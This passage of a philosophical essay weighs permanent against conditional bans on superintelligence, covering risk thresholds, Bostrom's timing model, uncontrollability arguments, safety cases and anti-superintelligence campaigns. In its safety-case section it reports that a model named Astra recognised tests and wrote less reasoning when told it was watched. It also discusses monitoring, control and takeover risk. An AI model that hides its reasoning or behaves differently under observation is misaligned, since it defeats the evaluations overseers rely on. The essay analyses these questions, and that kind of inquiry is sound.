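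Petersen's reply is weaker when applied to the methods engineers actually use. His button produces a finished servant, whereas real developers train a system, test it, and correct it repeatedly. If the system becomes a person during this process, the developers may be changing wants it already has. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* makes a related point about Emma, an imaginary whole-brain emulation (a working software copy of a human brain). Making her safe and useful would take intensive monitoring and repeated adjustment, and her developers would have an incentive to prevent her from *appearing* to suffer, which might not prevent the suffering itself. Someone who thinks a willing servant has no complaint could still object to how the developers made her willing.

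Some early evidence suggests that the two aims conflict in practice. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) reports studies that trained language models on different sets of principles. Some of the principles would help a model flourish if it were the kind of thing that can flourish, and others were meant to reduce the danger it posed to humanity. The studies found a substantial trade-off between flourishing and safety. Training models to be subordinate to human authority also created a risk for people, because it made the models easier to misuse. These results describe how models behave under a particular choice of principles and measures, and they don't show that any present model has interests.

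Anyone who thinks a superintelligence would be a person faces a dilemma if they accept both Schwitzgebel's argument and the engineer's. Aligning the machine would wrong it, but an unaligned one might kill us. We could avoid both by not building it. But Schwitzgebel points out that we could also avoid the wrong by building a machine that isn't a person, for example by making sure it isn't conscious. His objection doesn't apply to such a machine, however intelligent it is.

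Nobody knows how to tell which AI systems are conscious. Schwitzgebel doesn't expect anyone to settle the question within twenty years, and thinks that even a century is optimistic. He says we should not design AI systems to be safe and aligned unless we know that they lack humanlike moral standing. Applied to superintelligence, this would amount to a ban that only a discovery in the philosophy of mind could lift, and no improvement in safety would bring that discovery any closer.

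He thinks we could reasonably set the rule aside if all of humanity were at risk and the only way to save it were to create one safe, aligned superintelligent person. A company that says it has to build an aligned superintelligence before a reckless rival builds a dangerous one is claiming something close to this exception, and it would have to show that there was no other way.

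## When the risk of failure supports a permanent ban

The engineer who wrote to the newspaper doesn't want anyone to build superintelligence now. Growing more worried about that might lead her to say "never", but it wouldn't by itself justify a permanent ban. She could be nearly certain that a machine built this year would kill everyone and still have no objection to one built in 2080. To rule out the later machine, she needs a further premise, and a short calculation shows what that premise would have to establish.

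### The value of waiting

Let *V* be the value of success (the *B* of the earlier inequality), *L* the loss from failure and *p* the chance of failure, and set the value of never building at zero. Building is then worth

(1 − *p*) × *V* − *p* × *L*,

which is above zero only if

*p* < *V* / (*V* + *L*).

Suppose success is worth 1 and failure is worth −9. The threshold is then 10%, so building is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is lower than that. If the chance is 30% today, building is worth 0.7 − 2.7 = −2, and the engineer is right to oppose it. Now suppose safety research can cut the chance of failure to 5%, but the delay reduces the value of building by 0.2. Building is then worth 0.95 − 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.3, which is better than never building, which is worth 0. The engineer should therefore oppose building today but support it once the risk has fallen, even though the engineer's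 values haven't changed.

A very high estimate of the risk doesn't change this. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), an alignment researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. At that risk, building is worth −4 in the example, yet he asks for a slowdown until security and governance are good enough for people to stop later, when it matters. Soares is more pessimistic, but DT Next's *Loss of control* reports that he considers alignment an engineering challenge that people can solve, given time.

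For "never" to follow from the calculation, building has to be a bad bet at every future date. The chance of failure might always stay above the threshold, or the loss might be so great that the threshold is zero. Perhaps nobody could ever find out that the chance had fallen, or the research meant to lower it would itself be too dangerous. (*V* could also be negative, as Sparrow in effect claims, but his objection isn't about failure.)

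The calculation assigns a value of zero to never building superintelligence, even though people without it would still die of cancer and might start a nuclear war. It treats the harm from delay as fixed, although more people die the longer the delay lasts. It also assumes a single builder who can wait without a rival going first, and it adds up gains and losses without accounting for who receives them.

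### Deaths while people wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the risk of failure against the deaths that would continue without superintelligence. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked might cure most of what kills them.

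His first model is very simple. He counts only people who are alive now and gives them an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence works, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. This is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching the machine kills everyone at once, launching it now raises life expectancy as long as

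(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

The threshold formula gives the same answer. Compared with never launching, success adds 1,360 years and failure takes away 40, and 1,360/(1,360 + 40) is 97%. The gain here is 34 times the loss, whereas it was only one-ninth of the loss in the engineer's example. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would drop to 33%.

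Even with a 97% chance of killing everyone, the average number of years people live would go up, because the remaining 3% chance of living for 1,400 years raises the average more than the deaths lower it. That doesn't make the risk acceptable. Bostrom says that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and one of his later models gives extra years less weight when someone already has many.

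He also asks how long people should wait for the machine to become safer. As a rough illustration, suppose people have an average of 40 years left, which gives them about a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe starts at 50%, and each year of safety work removes a tenth of what remains. The first year lowers the risk to 45%, which is well worth a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. But once the risk has fallen to 20%, another year would lower it only to 18%, which barely makes up for the people who would die in the meantime. So people would launch after about nine years, with a one in five chance of killing everybody.

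Bostrom's own results look similar. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. If safety work achieves very little, people should often launch sooner, because they would gain little by waiting. For many settings, he recommends getting to a capable system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully, because he expects researchers to learn fastest when they can study the system itself. But if people expected treatments to slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching.

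In Bostrom's model, nobody should ever launch superintelligence if the initial risk is extremely high and safety work barely reduces it, which he calls a corner case.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* appalled several readers. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician who writes about AI risk, took it as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put it under the heading "A Very Bad Paper" in *AI #156 Part 2*. One commenter on LessWrong predicted that people would quote it as vague support for going faster, although its calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse all things considered, but he thought it might be one component of a better view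 and therefore worth working out. He had already asked readers, in an introductory note to the paper, not to fixate on the numbers.

The best length of delay depends mostly on whom we count. If people who might live in later centuries count too, extinction would take far more than 40 years of life per person alive today, and a delay of some decades seems a small loss in comparison. Bostrom mentions having argued in 2003 that, on that view, even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely. People alive today also disagree about how long to wait, since someone of 85 has much less time left than someone of 20. But these disputes are about the length of the delay, and an opponent who would replace Bostrom's nine years with ninety is still not supporting a permanent ban.

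(Some people fear the opposite mistake. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that a pause now might turn into "never" by accident.)

### A risk with a floor

Bostrom's corner case is the most direct argument for a permanent ban. It requires showing that no amount of research can reduce *p* below a certain level, and that this level is above the threshold.

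Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can fully control a superintelligence. In *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, Shapira links to a statement of this thesis that describes the control problem as "not solvable". According to that statement, we can hope for safer AI but not for "100 percent safe AI", and anything less is not safe enough when the danger is extinction.

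In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Yampolskiy considers a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car under the passenger's explicit control would stop at once, even in the middle of a motorway. A car that worked out what the passenger wanted might look for a place with a toilet, and one that acted on its own view of the passenger's interests might drive to a gym instead. The passenger has less control as the car uses more of its own judgement. Yampolskiy thinks people can't have both complete safety and complete control.

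He also proves that no machine can obey every order. If its owner says "Disobey!", the machine breaks the order whether it complies or refuses. The proof is sound, but armies function even though a soldier couldn't obey that order either.

If Yampolskiy is right that nobody can make a superintelligence completely safe, then *p*, the chance of extinction, is above zero, but it might still be one in a thousand. No bridge is completely safe either, and people cross bridges because the chance of a collapse is small enough. To justify a permanent ban, he has to show either that the lowest achievable *p* is high or that no chance of extinction is small enough to accept.

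His best reason for expecting a high floor is that the machine would have to stay safe for ever, which he compares to building a perpetual motion machine. If a superintelligence had a 0.1% chance of doing something fatal in any given year, it would more likely than not have done so within 700 years. But the argument fails if the yearly chance shrinks fast enough. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total would stay below 2%. Nobody has shown that the risk couldn't shrink like that, though nobody can promise that it would. The same reasoning also implies that humanity is doomed without superintelligence, since it already has some chance of destroying itself each year.

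A floor on the risk might also depend on how capable the machine is. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, rather than a ban on building it. People could raise these limits as safety techniques improve and human abilities change. If they are right about the danger, such a limit seems a more natural response than a ban on everything above human level.

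People who say that superintelligence can't be controlled do not always call for a permanent ban, though their claim implies one. An opinion piece in Scientific American warns that AI will become "inscrutable and uncontrollable", but calls for a stop to development only until people have had "a necessary safety conversation". If AI must become uncontrollable, it's hard to see how a conversation could make it safe to resume development.

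Others define superintelligence as uncontrollable. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, describes it as swarms of AI systems that could outcompete humanity "and which no human can control". A permanent ban on superintelligence in that sense is easy to defend, since few people want a machine that nobody can control. But it wouldn't cover an equally capable machine that people *could* control, and the definition can't settle whether such a machine is possible, which is what the two sides disagree about.

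### What undecidability rules out

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues published *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, which seems to offer a mathematical proof. The paper builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

Turing's idea was to suppose that someone had written a checker that could always tell whether a program will eventually stop. You could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker predicts that the program will stop, it runs forever, and if the checker predicts that it will run forever, it stops. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

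Alfonseca and colleagues adapt Turing's proof that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Suppose a checker could determine whether running any given program would harm people. For any harmless program T, we could write a new program that runs T and then, if T finishes, does something terrible. The new program harms people exactly when T stops, so we could use the checker to find out whether T stops. That would contradict Turing's result, so no perfect checker for harm can exist. Because a superintelligence could in principle run any program, containing it perfectly would require such a checker.

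The proof is much less alarming than it sounds because it only rules out a method that works for *every* program. Anyone who reads a program that prints "hello" and stops can see that it harms nobody. H. G. Rice proved in 1953 that nearly every interesting question about what programs do is undecidable in the same sense, but engineers still answer such questions about particular programs. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a mathematical proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, does what its specification says. They could do this because they had designed seL4 to make the proof possible.

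A regulator could use a checker that sometimes returns "I can't tell", and refuse permission whenever it does. Turing's result doesn't rule this out. The regulator would reject many harmless programs, but no theorem implies that it would reject every useful one.

The proof also doesn't depend on intelligence. Apart from its limited memory, a laptop can run any program too, so nobody can write a perfect checker for laptop software, but people don't treat this as a reason to ban laptops.

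Serious practical obstacles remain. The core of seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, all written by people, while a large language model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers set by a training algorithm. The seL4 team also had a precise specification to check the code against, but nobody has one for "does not harm people", and whether a program harms anyone depends on the world as well as the program. These are good reasons to think that *p* is high today and will be hard to reduce, but they don't prove that it has a floor.

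### An infinite loss

Yampolskiy's remark that anything short of complete safety is insufficient may rest on a different premise, namely that extinction is so bad that no chance of it is acceptable.

If *V* is 1, a loss of 99 gives a threshold of 1%, and a loss of 999,999 gives one in a million. If the loss is infinite, the threshold is zero, so nobody may build superintelligence while there is any chance of failure. Nobody can reduce that chance to exactly zero, so the ban is permanent.

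This premise forbids too much. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven, New York, in 2000, physicists examined whether it might destroy the earth. They could argue only that the chance was extremely small, so on this view they should never have switched it on. Air travel would also have to stop, because it might spread a disease that kills everyone. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. He argued that every course of action, including doing nothing, carries risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids them all.

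If extinction is an infinite loss, any chance of it makes an option infinitely bad. That applies to never building superintelligence as well as to building it, because an asteroid, a war or an engineered disease might kill everyone when a superintelligence might have prevented it. The calculation therefore gives no reason to prefer either option.

The obvious way to repair the argument is to choose whichever option makes extinction least likely. Suppose people have a 20% chance of eventually dying out without superintelligence, and that building one would carry a 5% chance of killing everyone but would remove all the other dangers if it worked. Someone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad should then want to build it. If the risk from building it were 50%, they should want to wait. Either way, they have to estimate and compare probabilities, which the appeal to infinity was supposed to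 make unnecessary.

An opponent could say instead that the loss is finite but enormous, because it includes everyone who would ever have lived. This is a reasonable view, but the threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *V*, and counting future people may raise *V* along with *L* if a successful superintelligence would give them far longer and better lives. Counting them does clearly reduce the relative loss from waiting, since a century's delay is a small part of a very long future.

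### Safety that nobody can show beforehand

Even if the risk could fall far enough, people might never be able to tell that it had. Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, raises a similar worry in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he doesn't claim precision. Experts still disagree about some of the most fundamental questions, and he doesn't expect them to settle these until it is too late to change course. So he thinks people should pause AI development now rather than wait for agreement.

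This could support a permanent ban if only a working superintelligence could provide the decisive evidence about superintelligence, because the evidence would then come too late however long people waited. But Irving doesn't say that. He thinks our actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and whether answers arrive too late depends partly on how fast the companies move. An earlier TIME profile, *Geoffrey Irving*, reports that he thought alignment was solvable but worried about how slowly researchers were solving it, which is a good reason to ask for more time.

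How much the builders must show also matters. In the engineer's example the threshold was 10%, so they would need a convincing argument that the chance of failure was low enough, not a proof of safety. Other industries already rely on such arguments, called safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore platform operators after fire and explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator claims that the platform is safe enough, divides this into smaller claims, such as that the crew could reach the lifeboats during a fire, and supplies evidence for each. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes the same for the most advanced AI systems, and uses "safe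 enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk.

OpenAI took up the idea shortly before Irving's essay appeared. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it said that companies should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the contents. Developers would avoid rewarding models for cheating, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and monitor training closely enough for an alarm to pause a run automatically. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would review each case and any of them could veto the run.

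OpenAI and Irving disagree more about what to do than about the evidence. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, it wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relied heavily on isolating its models from the internet. Given this uncertainty, Irving wants to pause, while OpenAI wants to continue one run at a time, when its reviewers are satisfied.

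OpenAI's approach makes some sense for today's models, because a safety case for a training run can depend on good containment. A safety case for a superintelligence would be much harder to make. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and three colleagues set out the main ways to argue that an AI system is safe. Its makers can argue that it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that they could stop it, that it wouldn't try to cause one, or that other AI systems they have reason to trust judge it safe. A superintelligence wouldn't be weak, and people probably couldn't stop it. So its makers would have to show that it wouldn't try to cause a catastrophe, or that the AI systems judging it safe wouldn't.

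Evidence of that kind has become harder to get. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Reed, summarising an interview about the companies' alignment plans, reports that the plans could work, but that all the evidence comes from models still below human level in important respects.

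OpenAI's guidelines respond to part of this problem. Under them, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds at which such recognition would block a model. Altman and Brockman later proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of ability, and focus at the first level on whether people can still monitor the model. But InfoCom reports that they left open who would enforce this. They also suggested measuring ability mainly by how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI published for its own models.

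A rule of "no safety case, no superintelligence" is a conditional ban, and Bostrom's paper models one mathematically. In one version, people run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The best policy is to launch soon if the machine keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than launch on a fixed date. Bostrom assumes fairly crude tests, which can pick out a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, the distinction the engineer would care about most with a threshold of 10%.

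Monitoring may keep getting harder as machines become more capable, until nobody can make an honest safety case. The rule would then forbid superintelligence permanently in practice, even though it still states a condition for allowing it. Researchers could try to meet this condition, whereas Ramsey's, on one reading, is impossible to meet by definition. The engineer could reasonably expect that nobody will ever succeed, but this is a prediction about research into how AI systems work, and she should drop it if somebody does.

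### Knowledge that nobody can take back

The arguments so far assume that research makes superintelligence safer. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, worried that research was the source of the danger. His 2000 Wired essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, considered genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but Joy feared that small groups or even individuals could misuse the newer technologies once they had the knowledge, and that the products might then copy themselves. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

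This adds a premise that the engineer's calculation left out, namely that there won't be just one builder. Suppose a careful laboratory could build a superintelligence with a 1% chance of disaster, well below the 10% threshold. If 100 laboratories use the same knowledge, and each has an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Most of the later builders would probably be less careful than the first, so the true figure could be worse. Safety research might also help less than hoped. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of extinction. With a better technique, a reckless company could decide that its gamble had become worth taking.

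Joy's argument is stronger for a virus than for a superintelligence. Someone who has a virus's genetic sequence may need only a modest laboratory, while the largest AI models need buildings full of specialised chips, which governments can find and count. If better methods greatly reduced the number of chips required, Joy's comparison would fit much better. A first superintelligence that worked might also stop reckless people from building others. (Sparrow would not find this reassuring.)

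Relinquishment has a more basic problem as a reason for a permanent ban, because people who give up studying advanced AI may also give up the means of making it safe. If the chance of failure is 30% when they stop, it might stay at 30% for ever, and the ban would continue to look right partly because it had stopped research that might have lowered the risk. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued against Joy that giving up whole fields would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it. He preferred to give up only particular pieces of dangerous knowledge. In 2005 he and Joy jointly criticised the United States government for publishing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. A similarly selective approach to AI might keep certain training methods secret and leave alignment research open, though it isn't always obvious in advance which work belongs in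 which category.

### A rule with no probability in it

The teacher's objection doesn't rely on any of this, because it is a side constraint and doesn't depend on *p*, the chance of failure. She would write the same letter if that chance fell from 30% to 5%, or to zero.

Someone who says "no risk of extinction is acceptable" could mean that extinction is an infinite loss, or that it is wrong to expose everyone to such a risk. These views can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose again that people have a 20% chance of dying out without superintelligence and a 5% chance if they build one. If extinction is infinitely bad, they should build it, since that lowers the chance of extinction. A constraint against exposing everyone to the risk would still forbid building it, because the constraint limits what people may do to one another and doesn't require them to prevent every death from other causes,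 such as an asteroid.

The constraint is a better basis for a long ban than infinite loss is, but its defenders face Nozick's problem of saying how small a risk must be before the rule stops applying. If they set the threshold at one in a million, the ban ends when someone shows that the risk is smaller than that. If they set it at zero, the ban may never end, but they are still making a failure objection.

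## What the campaigns and bills against superintelligence say

Most public texts against superintelligence call for a conditional ban, usually because people might lose control of the technology. Two call for a permanent ban. One is the platform of the protest group Stop AI, and the other is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in the United States Congress in September 2026. Neither appeals to God or nature. The teacher, who thinks we have no right to make a mind above our own, might support both, but neither includes her reason.

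### Pauses, priorities and pace

In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders noted in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

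The letter asked for a pause of at least six months, which would pass whether or not anybody had learned anything. But it also asked companies to spend the time agreeing on safety rules, and said that people should develop powerful AI only once they were confident that they could manage the risks. That confidence, rather than the passing of six months, may have been the real condition for ending the pause. The companies didn't pause, so nobody had to decide which condition applied.

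The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz didn't sign the letter, but he was glad at the time that it existed. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he says this was a mistake, because critics have used the letter ever since to claim that anyone who worries about AI must want an immediate pause.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed it while running companies that were trying to build very powerful AI. Signing didn't contradict their work, since the statement identifies a danger but contains no demand to stop development.

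According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei said in February that he was in favour of trying to slow down if other countries did. These are conditions for starting a pause, not for lifting one. If every company waits for the others to go first, the pause never starts and the question of when to lift it doesn't arise.

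In July 2026 more than 1,000 scientists at leading AI companies warned, apparently in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) reported that Sanders quoted the line when he announced his bill. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, which ANI summarised as putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. People who object to the *speed* of development are making a mild failure objection, because they assume that superintelligence will be built and want it to take longer.

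### Groups that ask for a ban

PauseAI, a campaign that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The demand for safety is technical, but democratic control is a separate demand because solving alignment wouldn't provide it.

Stop AI, whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, demands a permanent ban, mainly because it argues that nobody could ever prove a superintelligence safe for all time. This argument is close to Yampolskiy's thesis, and it is a real example of permanent opposition based on technical failure.

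The British nonprofit ControlAI calls for a ban on superintelligence because of the risk of extinction. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, asked governments to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while countries built international institutions, and then to develop powerful AI that people could control. A fixed period is easier to check than a condition, but it could end before anyone had solved the problem of control, or keep the ban in force after someone had.

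ControlAI also drafted a bill on superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British parliament. It is a private member's bill, which an individual member brings without the government's backing, and Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti (2026), urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot". This argument is about when a ban should begin, and it supports a five-year ban as much as a permanent one.

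The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training any AI system using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval for anything above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored building. The coalition would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence.

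Under these limits, nobody could train another model on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The halt might last for decades, but it is conditional, because the institute's researchers want it to last only until people solve the critical problems of alignment. They also say that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement, so those two would presumably have to agree that the problems had been solved. Either might refuse if it thought the other would gain more from lifting the ban.

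The institute wants the halt mainly because a misaligned machine might take over. But its researchers point out that a halt would also prevent mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful AI, so people who don't worry about misalignment might support it too. Those people might want the halt to continue even after the institute's condition for ending it had been met.

| Text | Main ground | Duration | What would end it |
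|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (March 2023) | Failure | At least six months | Time, and perhaps confidence that people can manage the risks |
| Extinction statement (May 2023) | Failure | No ban | Not applicable |
| ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) | Failure | 20 years | Time |
| PauseAI's demand | Failure, and who has control | Conditional | Knowing how to build the systems safely and keep them under democratic control |
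| Stop AI's demand | Failure, which it thinks nobody can rule out | Permanent | Nothing |
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Several, including failure and consent | Conditional | Not before scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty | Failure | Conditional, perhaps decades | A solution to the critical problems of alignment |
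| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), in the line Sanders quoted | Failure | No ban in that line | Not applicable |
| Amodei's essay (September 2026) | Failure | Slower development, no ban | Not applicable |
| Sanders and Casar's bill: ban on superintelligence | Mostly failure, with some concern about misuse | Permanent | Nothing stated |
| Sanders and Casar's bill: pause on other advanced AI | Failure | Conditional | A working regulator with rules in place |

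### The two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, at least until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably". By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected by running the same petition.

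"Not lifted before" rules out ending the ban while either condition is unmet, but doesn't require anyone to end it once both are met. If a parent says "no pudding before you finish your peas", the child will reasonably expect pudding afterwards, though the parent hasn't promised any. Most people probably read the statement the same way. Someone who wants a permanent ban could still sign it without contradicting herself, because she agrees that nobody should lift the ban before both conditions are met.

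The condition about public support can also keep the ban in place after scientists are satisfied. Suppose that in 2045 nearly every expert correctly agrees that people can build a safe and controllable superintelligence. The engineer would have no objection left, but voters could still refuse for any reason, including that they don't want to live beside such a machine or that they think making one is a sin. The teacher could therefore vote against it because of her objection, even though the statement doesn't mention that objection.

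Whether this could make the ban permanent depends on what "strong" means. Suppose 40% of people object to superintelligence on principle. If two thirds of the public must be in favour, support can never exceed 60%, so the ban stays however good the evidence of safety becomes. If a bare majority is enough, the other 60% could lift it. The statement doesn't give a figure. It also doesn't specify whether the public means Americans or everyone on earth, which could matter even more.

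The second condition is still different from a religious objection. Someone who thinks it wrong to decide everyone's future without asking them can accept the public's answer either way. The teacher would accept it only while her side was winning, because even after a vote in favour she would still think people had no right to make such a mind.

The word "controllably" adds another condition. A machine might be safe because it was kind, even though nobody could overrule it. If scientists agreed that it was safe but denied that it was controllable, the ban would stay. So the statement gives some protection against the kind master that Sparrow objects to. It gives less protection against a machine that only its owners can control, and people who feared such owners would have to rely on the condition about public support.

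The preamble lists many more worries than the two conditions do. It mentions people becoming economically obsolete, the loss of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, threats to national security, and human extinction. A machine could be safe and controllable and still leave most people with nothing useful to do, which some of them would experience as a loss of dignity. Consensus about safety would not resolve that complaint. Anyone who signed to protect dignity is therefore relying on the public to agree with them, unless they count a loss of dignity as a harm that makes the machine unsafe.

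The preamble also presents the signatories as opposing "a rush to superintelligence", which suggests that they might accept a slower approach, and some plainly would. In comments that the Future of Life Institute published, Bengio writes about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Russell describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures, not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense". Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser on nuclear weapons, opposes releasing the technology "until and unless" its developers know that it can't escape human control.

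It's harder to tell what would satisfy some of the others. The actor Stephen Fry calls superintelligence "a frontier too far" and says that by definition we could neither understand nor control it. If he is right, the scientists' condition can never be met, and the conditional ban he signed is in effect permanent. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, says the pursuit of superintelligence threatens "the very foundations of our common humanity", and she wants AI that serves dignity and justice. She might well still object if the machine were proven to work, though she doesn't say so.

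Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls making superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Since he lists immorality separately from danger, he may think it would be immoral even if it were safe. But in the previous sentence he objects to machines "that nobody knows how to control", so he could mean only that taking such a risk is immoral. Mark Beall, another signatory, says that superintelligence "could be the ultimate expression of human hubris". He limits this to superintelligence "without proper safeguards", so he seems to mean a kind of hubris that better engineering would prevent.

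People can sign a petition for different reasons, and this one would have far fewer signatories if they had to agree on theirs. Their disagreement would matter if scientists announced that they had solved the problem. Russell would presumably be ready to discuss lifting the ban, Fry might reply that whatever the scientists had built couldn't be superintelligence, and Robinson might ask how it would affect people who no longer had any part in running the world.

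### Why a condition can seem worse than "never"

Dean Ball, an opponent of the statement who later criticised the idea of a handover to AI, found a conditional ban harder to accept than a permanent one. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said that we should never build superintelligence. He was concerned about the words "until proven safe", because he didn't see how existing AI research could continue under such a rule.

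Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, was surprised. He had thought the condition was there to make the statement more appealing to people like Ball.

Ball's reaction makes some sense. A petition for a permanent ban can be read as an expression of values, like an early petition against slavery, a comparison he accepted. A conditional ban brings to mind an official who has to check whether the condition has been met, and who might need the power to inspect or forbid a great deal of ordinary research. Ball expected that stopping superintelligence everywhere would take a global body with dangerous powers. But a permanent ban would also need enforcement, and would need it indefinitely. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have stayed silent.

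Ball's phrase is also stricter than the statement's, which calls for broad scientific consensus, not proof. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, doesn't think anyone could prove a superintelligence safe. He wants the risk to be very low, "not zero", before people build one.

A commenter on his post raised a better objection, asking whether any technology had ever met both conditions. If fire, printing and cars all failed to win strong public support before people used them, the conditions might stop AI more or less for ever. The objection is partly unfair, since the statement covers only superintelligence and welcomes other AI tools. But the point about public support is serious, because people usually come to trust a technology by using it, and here they would have to approve it beforehand.

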